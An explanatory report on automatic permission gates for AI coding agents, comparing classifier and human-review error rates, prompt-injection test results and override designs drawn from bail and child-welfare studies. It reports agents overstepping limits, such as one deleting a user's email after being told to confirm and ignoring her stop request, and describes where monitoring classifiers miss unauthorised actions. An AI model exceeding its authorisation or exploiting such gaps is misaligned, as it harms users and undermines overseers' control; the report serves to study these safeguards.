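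*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier findings that few people read or understand the permission screens they see when installing software, and that they accept consent notices that look familiar. With AI agents, the request may also leave out information needed to judge the action, such as what the agent did ten steps earlier. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

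Some users supervise the agent by watching its output and interrupting when needed. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces an Anthropic study which found that experienced users increasingly let Claude Code run without manual approval. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises the study, the use of full automatic approval rose from 20 per cent among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 per cent among those with at least 750. The rate at which people interrupted Claude also rose, from 5 to about 9 per cent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study, hypothesises that developers who supervise an agent this way read its approval requests less closely. If that is right, some of them approve requests carelessly because they have decided to watch the work as a whole.

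Watching an agent works only if the person is there and can stop it in time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting her email anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Only 20 per cent of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* checked afterwards by logging or auditing what their agents did.

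### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic responded by moving most of these decisions from the user to the classifier in auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while sessions launched from scripts and those configured for US health-privacy rules still started in manual mode.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that Claude Code runs searches and file reads without a check because they can't change anything. It also lets Claude edit files inside the project folder, since the user can review and reverse those edits. The user's narrow rules still apply, but auto mode suspends very broad ones. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere on the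 computer and tasks that Claude hands to other agents.

For each of these actions, the classifier first outputs a single yes or no on whether to block it, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the output is yes, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons step by step before making the final decision. An action that passes the first stage runs at once, so Claude Code uses the slower, more expensive reasoning only on actions that look suspicious.

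The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations so that they can't sway the classifier, and removes tool output because hostile instructions usually enter there. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The score therefore depends on both what the user authorised and how much harm the action could do. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code project, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

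After a block, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the refusal. This usually keeps the work going, but *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that continuing can feel like overreach if the user objected to the aim itself. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

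### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and on artificial attempts to send private data outside.

| Test | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real unauthorised actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
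| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95 per cent of the false positives but more than doubled the false negatives. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions a week, 28 of them harmful, it would prevent about 800 mistaken blocks and let through about three more harmful actions. If each harm costs $2,000, the second stage is worthwhile only if a mistaken block costs more than about $7.

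A mistaken block is often less of a problem than that, because Claude tries again. But each block counts towards the limit of twenty. Even if every action were harmless, a long session would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions with the first stage alone, or about 5,000 with both stages. The user would then be back to approving prompts.

The false-negative rate of 17 per cent comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 per cent. A sample of 1,000 with the same rate would narrow the interval to between 15 and 19 per cent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed.

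Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to. A better estimate of the harm wouldn't have helped in these cases. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### People against the check

Whether this miss rate is acceptable depends on what people would have caught. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

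The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode stopped 937, or 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Human review would have added almost nothing to auto mode. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6 per cent. This matters for the rule that returns control to the user after repeated blocks, because the user takes over just when the agent has been proposing suspicious actions. A user who has seen few prompts that day may read more carefully than a tired one, but even the fresh testers let through more than four in five dangerous commands.

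With over a thousand testers, chance can't explain a gap this large, but the experiment's design leaves more room for doubt. Anthropic ran the experiment and had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where their own code wasn't at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than someone protecting a live database. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers stopped, or whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If the position wasn't random, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent could partly reflect differences between testers.

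The experiment also compared auto mode with the way people ordinarily click to approve actions, not with careful review. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The result supports using auto mode in place of an inattentive reviewer, but it provides little evidence on whether auto mode should replace an engineer who reads the commands before a bank's database migration.

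Anthropic also used a model to review real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This avoids the artificial setting, but people choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People did much better in Yan's preregistered study, in which 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for one day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve each action blocked 59.6 per cent of this overreach, over four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

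The tasks differed in ways that would help Yan's participants. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third were for actions they should have stopped. Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command among dozens of technical ones. The assistant's overreach in Yan's study was also milder, and participants treated some of it as helpful. Of those asked to approve every action, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent let it post publicly that they were travelling.

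In another group, a model had already approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked only 53.9 per cent of the actions that went too far. With so few people, the difference from the first group could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that fewer prompts made participants stricter.

A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only 39.6 per cent. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two thirds of the overreach they saw. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already removed the worst actions, though the study didn't test that. Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still,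 the result suggests that users' own rules may not improve a gate.

### Tests on harder cases

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, to plant artificial attacks in real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo had kept some attacks secret, and the classifier caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, so Anthropic hadn't merely fitted it to known examples. It also missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught.

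The first independent evaluation produced far worse figures. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to run or maintain software. Each made the user's goal clear but not the permitted scope or risk. The requests led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 81.0 per cent of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation (95 per cent interval 73.8 to 87.4 per cent).

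More than a third of the actions were of types that auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. Among the 160 actions it did examine, the classifier missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the authorised ones. Making it stricter would therefore have blocked even more legitimate work. Ji and colleagues say their figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they chose ambiguous requests on purpose. They also tested the version available in April, which Anthropic has since improved.

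The two results show that the error rate depends strongly on the cases. Suppose the check misses 11 per cent of clearly dangerous commands, as in the tester experiment, and 81 per cent of ambiguous ones. It would then miss 18 per cent of harmful actions overall if a tenth of them are ambiguous, and 46 per cent if half are. An operator whose staff give vague instructions about shared systems should expect a miss rate nearer 46 per cent, and may gain more from asking the agent to confirm the scope before it starts than from adjusting the classifier. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends this kind of confirmation.

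### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex relies first on its sandbox, so its reviewer agent judges only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In a blog post, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*, the developer Vaughan (2026) writes that the reviewer grades actions by risk, can approve low and medium risks if the policy permits, and always refuses critical ones.

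The size of the sandbox is an important part of the gate in this design. If the sandbox is too small, the reviewer has to judge many routine actions. OpenAI advises operators to add specific safe folders to the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve those requests.

According to OpenAI, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode. Auto-review approves around 99 per cent of the actions it checks, which is higher than the 97 per cent approval rate that Anthropic found worrying in people. Neither rate is very informative without a count of the dangerous actions among those approved. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that organisations can export records of approval decisions, which would let them check a sample.

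Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from a testing company, Trajectory Labs, in July 2026. The test ran 72 scenarios ten times each and covered *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take over an agent. Anthropic reports that no attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

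These figures reflect differences between the models more than differences between the checks. With every permission check switched off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Without Auto-review, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time, and Auto-review prevented roughly two thirds of those successes. OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results.

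Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the ten runs of each scenario are closely related. With only 72 separate scenarios, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be about 4 per cent. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison wanted more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026). Crosley (2026) writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later in August the security researcher Rehberger reported attacks that succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of five runs. Five runs can't establish a general success rate, but they show that it isn't zero.

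### A rule that sends rare, uncertain and costly decisions to people

Auto mode and Auto-review depend on a language model's judgement, so it is hard to predict exactly what they will stop. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) proposes a rule that an organisation can calculate from records of its past work. The rule sends a decision to a person if the situation is rare, if people or systems have handled it in many different ways, or if a lot of money is involved.

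They applied the rule to a public record of a multinational company's purchasing, with 251,734 cases and almost 1.6 million events. They describe each situation, or *state*, by the latest step in the process, the type of item, whether the company checks the invoice against delivered goods, the value band, and whether a person or a computer system acted. This gives 668 states. For a state *s*, the agent must ask a person if

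*N*(*s*) < *τ*, or *H*(*s*) > *h*₀, or *w*(*s*) > *w*₀.

*N*(*s*) is the number of times the state appears in the records. Pal and Bhattacharya set *τ* at 50, so a state that appears fewer than 50 times counts as rare.

The entropy *H*(*s*) measures uncertainty about the next step. It is calculated as *H*(*s*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the share of past occasions on which step *a* came next. Entropy is 0 bits if the same step always follows and 2 bits if four steps are equally likely. If one step follows 80 per cent of the time and two others 10 per cent each, it is 0.92 bits. A change of approval for certain high-value items had 1,379 past examples but an entropy of 3.07 bits, about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely steps. The rule would send it to a person even though it isn't rare.

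*w*(*s*) stands for the cost of a mistake. It equals log(1 + *V*(*s*)), where *V*(*s*) is the average value of the transactions in a state, divided by the highest such logarithm in any state. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.6. If the most valuable state averaged 1 million, a state would reach the threshold at an average of about 4,000. But if someone added a state averaging 100 million, a state would need an average of about 63,000 to reach it, and the agent could handle much larger transactions alone although nothing about them had changed. An operator would do better to set a fixed limit in money.

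To test the rule, Pal and Bhattacharya simulated a simple agent that always chose the next step that was most common in the first 80 per cent of cases. They then compared its choices with the recorded steps in the remaining 50,347 cases. A case counted as safely completed if every step the agent took alone matched the record.

| Uncertainty threshold *h*₀ | Agent's steps that matched | Cases safely completed | Cases completed correctly without a person | Decisions sent to a person, per case |
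|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 bits | 68.4% | 55.6% | 3.3% | 3.02 |
| 2.00 bits | 63.7% | 49.6% | 16.1% | 2.26 |
| 2.25 bits | 61.5% | 45.2% | 23.1% | 1.90 |

Raising the threshold from 1.50 to 2.25 bits saves 112 human decisions per 100 cases, but about ten more of those cases fail. That is about 11 human decisions saved for each additional failure. Pal and Bhattacharya express the same trade-off as a cost per case, which adds the cost of the agent's steps, the extra cost of each human decision and a penalty for each mistake the agent makes alone. If a human decision costs $4 more than an automatic one, the higher threshold saves money only if a failed case costs less than about $43.

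A small change in the threshold can also greatly change how many cases are completed without any human decision. In the full record, raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 bits increased the share of steps the agent could take alone from 53.3 to 72.2 per cent, and the share of cases with no human decision from 7.1 to 49.6 per cent. Many cases pass through the same few busy states, such as creating an order or recording an invoice. Once the rule lets the agent handle those states alone, the rest of the case may not need a person.

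None of these settings would be good enough for real purchasing, since even the strictest leaves a mismatch in 44 per cent of cases. The rate is high partly because the agent is crude, and some mismatches may not be mistakes, since a different next step can be acceptable. But the test may also understate errors, because it assumes that people always decide correctly, which Anthropic's and Yan's results make hard to believe.

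The rule checks whether a state is rare, but an agent can take a rare action in a common state. In the full record, 1.1 per cent of events fell in states with fewer than 200 examples, while 4.6 per cent of decisions involved a combination of state and action with fewer than 200 examples. Pal and Bhattacharya consider the second figure more important, but their rule counts only states. The rule also suits repetitive office work better than programming, where an agent seldom meets the same situation 50 times.

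### Scores that nobody has tested

Other proposed scores have much less evidence behind them. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) has a language model score an action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as consent, privacy and reversibility, in each relevant context. It then multiplies the weighted average of these scores by 100. In its sample scheme, the agent may act alone below 30, needs safeguards from 30 to 60, and must ask a person above 60.

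Averaging can hide a serious risk on one dimension. If an action scores 1 for irreversibility and 0.1 on four other equally weighted dimensions, its overall score is 28 and the agent may proceed. AURA also calculates how unevenly the risk is spread and recommends a closer look when it is concentrated, but the sample thresholds don't use that measure. Satta Chiris and Mishra illustrate the method with a web agent that fills in a registration form and scores 58. They don't report how often AURA allows harmful actions or stops harmless ones.

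*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) grades a whole agent as low, medium or high on twelve dimensions, and one "high" puts it in the top tier. This prevents low grades on other dimensions from averaging away a danger, but it can put too many agents in the top tier. If an agent had an independent 10 per cent chance of a "high" on each dimension, 72 per cent of agents would end up there, and the tier would do little to show which ones need attention first. The paper demonstrates the framework only on an illustrative example.

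Yan measured a simpler scoring step, in which a language model labels an agent's tools by their consequences, such as deleting data or spending money. When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five received different action labels across runs. In a simulation where a user banned one kind of action, the labels let through 14 per cent of the tools that the ban should have stopped and blocked 4 per cent of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut the share wrongly let through to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent. This didn't help with tools that the model had labelled wrongly but confidently, and Yan concluded that the labels weren't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on their own.

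## Where human judgement stays and how well it works

A gate that runs without a reviewer still depends on people, who decide what it measures, what information it uses and when to ignore its result. They exercise judgement at five points, most of them less visible than a reviewer clicking "approve".

### Five places where people still decide

People first choose what the score measures. Anthropic wants to know whether a model could automate dangerous research in any field, and it uses AI research as an early proxy because its staff understand that field best. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that this approach is probably sound but wants evidence that models will automate AI research before other fields, such as biology. If models automated another field first, Anthropic could measure its proxy accurately and still miss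 the danger.

People's choices also affect the measurements that are compared with a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model makes AI code run faster, where a 300-fold speed-up represents about 40 hours of expert work. The model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and check its work. This was more than twice its result with the standard scaffold, so the engineers' choice of scaffold determined whether the model reached the 300-fold mark. Under time pressure, staff also used the model to debug its own tests. Anthropic doesn't think this posed a significant risk, but it acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence its own measurement this way.

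People also decide where to set the threshold. In one of Anthropic's biology trials, experts use a model to write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders count the critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic used to treat an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6, it consulted experts and lowered the threshold to 1.8, so a model now has to help people considerably more before it triggers the warning. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both thresholds, so the change didn't affect this decision. But the group using the previous model, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 in a slightly longer trial, only about one failure above the old threshold.

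Fourth, people can override a decision, as when a Codex user retries a denied action. Finally, they can change the rule, as Anthropic did when it dropped the lower of its two research thresholds.

Researchers have measured the effects of overrides mainly in courts and child-welfare offices. Their findings apply to AI gates only by analogy, but they show how people respond to a score when making serious decisions in their actual jobs.

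### What a recommendation adds to a score

A score of 12 out of 20 describes a case. Adding "release recommended" gives advice on what to do but no extra information about the risk, so a person who used the score only to estimate risk would make the same decision with or without the recommendation.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied how recommendations affected bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there already received a prediction of whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date. In June 2011, a new policy kept the same risk calculation but recommended against money bail (money a defendant must post to leave jail) when the predicted risk was low or moderate. Albright compared these cases with high-risk ones, which got no such recommendation, and found that the policy increased lenient decisions by 50 per cent.

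The policy also required judges to consider the prediction, so part of the increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored it. To estimate how often judges had already used the risk level, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The way decisions there changed after the policy suggested that judges had already used it in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. As a further check, Albright looked at minor charges against people with no risk factors, where a prediction adds almost no information. Lenient decisions rose there too, by about 15 percentage points.

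Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime, because they can point to the people who designed the recommendation. The results fit this explanation better than the idea that judges simply learned more about risk, though some judges may have read the recommendation as a policy instruction. The study doesn't establish whether the more lenient decisions were better.

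An advisory score in an AI gate is no longer purely advisory once someone sets a threshold on it. If a developer adds "low risk, approval recommended" to an agent's permission prompts, users will probably approve more actions, even if they could already see the same risk grade. The effect may not be as large as in Kentucky, where judges had careers and reputations to protect.

### Whether judges' overrides beat the algorithm

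An override is useful only if the person is right more often than the score when the two differ. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured this for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Judges there see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain, and they often override it, both to release and to detain.

The method compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because otherwise a strict judge would look more accurate just by releasing fewer people. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 150 of them are later rearrested or miss court. The algorithm would release the 800 with the lowest risk scores. If only 130 of those would have been rearrested or missed court, the judge's departures from the score led to 20 more such cases.

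Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues could estimate it because the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release some of the kinds of defendant that strict judges detain, and what those defendants do after release suggests what the detained ones would have done.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm.

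These better judges would have been hard to identify in advance. They had similar experience, demographics and political affiliations to the others, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and financial resources, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overweighted an out-of-state address. They became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

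To identify its good reviewers, an organisation therefore has to record their overrides and check how the cases turned out. It can't identify them from their CVs or from how often they disagree with the score.

The results come from one city and rely on estimates for the people who stayed in jail, although they held up under several other estimation methods. Bail law also gives judges an unusually narrow aim, which makes mistakes easier to define. Someone deciding whether to release an AI model may legitimately consider benefits that a risk score leaves out, so departing from the score isn't necessarily a prediction error.

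### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's past contact with public services. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home scores 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave the report uninvestigated.

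Faulty database queries sometimes returned zeros for parts of a family's record, so workers saw some scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions from August 2016 to December 2017. The faulty scores gave them a rare chance to study mistakes in real use, because no agency could ethically give its staff false scores about children as an experiment.

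The workers responded to the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the reports that would have needed a supervisor's approval to drop. Afterwards, they investigated 71 per cent of such reports, while the share they investigated overall stayed at about 45 per cent.

But the workers also noticed when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the under-scored families they visited, compared with 15 per cent of the other families in this range. This suggests the workers were picking out families with real problems.

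Workers corrected high scores much less. Of the reports flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, they investigated 66 per cent overall and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. In a later paper with the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found a slight *automation bias*, a tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong, in the cases that needed approval. The approval step may have contributed, since it made only high scores harder to override.

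De-Arteaga and colleagues think two features of the workplace helped. Workers could still hear the call and look up the original records, so they weren't limited to the faulty inputs. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who started afterwards might be worse at spotting a wrong score, but the study couldn't test this.

These findings don't contradict those from the bail courts. In Allegheny, the question was whether people could notice a broken score. Angelova and colleagues asked whether people could beat a score that worked as intended, which is much harder. A reviewer may be good at the first task and bad at the second, so an operator could reasonably let staff report suspected faults but give them little freedom to override a sound score.

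### A randomised trial of a child-welfare score

The strongest evidence that people can work well with a score comes from another American county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial there with 4,681 cases. Teams of about five social workers reviewed hotline reports and chose which families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could look at an optional score from 1 to 20 predicting whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73 per cent of those decisions.

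Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children in the group with the score. The teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups, but with the score they moved investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm. Some of these children had low scores, and the teams didn't investigate more of the children with high scores.

The teams' notes suggest how this happened. With the family's history already summarised in a score, the workers talked more about what the score left out, such as the family's structure and recent changes in circumstances. A child with a long record may have a high score even if another visit would change little, and a new problem in a family with a short record may call for a visit. Besides the level of risk, which the score predicted, the workers could consider how much an investigation would help.

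Grimon and Mills also estimated the results of two stricter rules, one that let the algorithm decide alone and one that forced an investigation above a certain score. Both would probably have done worse than the workers who had the score. This part of the evidence is weaker because it relies on modelling, as the county couldn't legally or practically run an algorithm-only group. The trial tested an advisory score used in group discussion, so it doesn't show that one tired reviewer facing a binding gate would do as well.

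The benefit may also vary by office and fade over time. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, staff could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, the score made staff somewhat less likely to pursue low-risk reports but not higher-risk ones, and this effect faded over time. A short trial of a new gate could therefore overstate its long-run influence on reviewers.

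Human judgement can also correct for unfairness in a score, though the evidence is mixed on how much a score changes existing gaps. Fogliato and colleagues found that racial and economic gaps in the workers' decisions were smaller than the algorithm alone would have produced, but not significantly different from the gaps before they had the tool. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied the same tool with a different method and found that it reduced the gap between Black and white children.

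### When overrides help and when they harm

The child-welfare workers and the better judges had relevant information that the score didn't include. Whether someone has such information is the first thing to check before giving them the power to override. A person who reviews an agent's command may know that a folder contains the only copy of a client's data, a fact missing from the classifier's input. Someone who sees only the command and a risk grade has less information than the classifier uses, and can improve on its grade only by luck or better reasoning.

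Feedback matters too, although none of these studies varied it directly. A bail judge hears about released defendants who commit crimes but never learns which detained defendants would have behaved well. Similarly, at an AI gate, an operator will eventually notice many of the harmful actions that a reviewer let through but won't learn which blocked actions would have been harmless. A company that withholds a model learns little about what the public would have done with it.

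Inconsistency is one way overrides cause harm. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, many of them officers in Virginia who fill in a risk assessment before a defendant's bail hearing. One factor is whether the defendant has a job. One officer counted anything that occupied the person for 20 hours a week as a job, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Two identical defendants could therefore get different scores before any formal override.

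People who are blamed for only one kind of error tend to make the other kind. Several officers told Riley that they recommended detention for certain charges, such as rape or child abuse, even when the tool recommended release. One wanted the judge to take responsibility for releasing such a defendant: "let the judge override me". These officers expected trouble if a released person committed a crime, but hardly any if a harmless person stayed in jail.

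Suppose letting a harmful case through costs an organisation $2,000 and stopping a harmless one costs $500. If *p* is the probability that a case is harmful, stopping it is cheaper when 2,000*p* is greater than 500(1 − *p*), or *p* is above 20 per cent. Now suppose the reviewer takes full blame for harm but feels only a tenth of the cost of a mistaken stop. The $500 becomes $50, and the reviewer's threshold falls to 2.4 per cent. The reviewer will therefore stop every case with a probability of harm between 2.4 and 20 per cent, although the organisation would lose less by letting them through.

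Blame can also make people too lenient. The judges in Albright's study became more willing to release defendants once the recommendation protected them from blame. Karnofsky described pressure on assessors at AI companies that also favours release. Whoever designs an override should ask whether reviewers would be blamed more for being too strict or too lenient, and expect them to avoid that error by making the other too often.

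### Four override designs

An organisation can forbid overrides, allow them with written reasons, allow only those that make the decision more cautious, or require a second reviewer to agree. A hypothetical gate helps to compare these designs. Of 1,000 cases, it lets 800 through, of which 16 are harmful, and stops 200, of which 60 are harmful. As before, each harm costs $2,000 and each mistaken stop costs $500.

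A skilled reviewer releases 40 per cent of the harmless cases that the gate stopped, but also 10 per cent of the harmful ones. Among the cases the gate let through, this reviewer stops 50 per cent of the harmful ones and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. A second kind of reviewer overrides the gate at random, releasing 20 per cent of the cases it stopped and stopping 5 per cent of the cases it let through. The table gives the total loss under each design, excluding the reviewers' time.

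| Design | Skilled reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| No override | $102,000 | $102,000 |
| Override in either direction, with written reasons | $78,000 | $130,000 |
| Override only towards caution | $94,000 | $120,000 |
| Override only if a second, equally good reviewer independently agrees | $84,000 | $105,000 |

Free overrides are the best design with skilled reviewers and the worst with random ones. They save money here only if skilled reviewers handle more than about 54 per cent of cases. If skilled reviewers handled 10 per cent, the share of judges who beat the algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study, free overrides would cost about $23,000 more than allowing no overrides.

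Forbidding overrides is safest when nobody knows how good the reviewers are, but staff may then use their judgement to adjust the inputs to the score instead. One officer told Riley that, when a defendant was close to the cutoff, they would change the answers on employment or drug use to see whether the recommendation changed, and keep the new answers if they thought them legitimate. A formal override would at least have left a record of the disagreement. Forbidding overrides also removes the protection that workers provided in Allegheny when the scores were wrong, so the operator needs another way for staff to report a broken score and pause the gate.

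The calculation assumes that writing down reasons doesn't change the decision. Written reasons are useful mainly because someone can later compare them with the outcomes and learn which reviewers to trust. Virginia requires officers to justify each formal override in a short paragraph and limits overrides to 15 per cent of the tool's recommendations. Riley found that officers could get round the limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court without recording an override. An audit that counted only formal overrides would miss this influence on the court.

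Allowing overrides only towards caution makes more sense as harm becomes more expensive. If each harm cost $20,000 instead of $2,000, this design would have the lowest loss with skilled reviewers, at $238,000, compared with $311,000 for the second-reviewer design and $390,000 with no overrides. With random reviewers, the loss would be $394,000, only slightly more than with no overrides. A rule that lets a person stop the agent but never override a block is therefore reasonable for a command that could destroy a company's only backup. For routine actions, mistaken stops would accumulate under the same rule, and one-sided blame would make the problem worse.

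Requiring a second reviewer loses some of the benefit of skilled overrides but prevents most of the damage from random ones. This works only if the two people judge separately. If the second sees the first one's conclusion and nearly always signs it, the result is the same as with free overrides, except that the organisation pays another salary. The second reviewer should see the evidence and record a view before learning what the first decided. Allegheny required supervisors to approve overrides in one direction only, which combines the two designs and may explain why workers corrected low scores better than high ones.

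### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

A release decision depends on judgement once every new model passes the available tests. This happened in February 2026, when Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. That was the research threshold, which Anthropic dropped later that month. The model had reached the limits of most of the automated tests, so they no longer provided useful evidence that it was below the threshold.

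Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed better scaffolding and tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They said the model struggled to manage week-long tasks and to understand the organisation's priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent. Some of that spread must come from differences between jobs, but it also suggests that the respondents weren't measuring the same thing.

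Anthropic had also used a survey for Opus 4.5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, not the employees, after specialist teams wrote a report and an internal group called Alignment Stress Testing criticised it. Anthropic admitted that its case was weaker than for any previous model and that it was in a "gray zone", where it couldn't tell how far the model was from the threshold.

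METR later raised several objections to the survey in an outside review of Anthropic's February risk report. The most serious was that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, Anthropic could have reported the same result, that none of them thought the model met the threshold, even though a 40 per cent chance of having crossed a safety threshold would be alarming.

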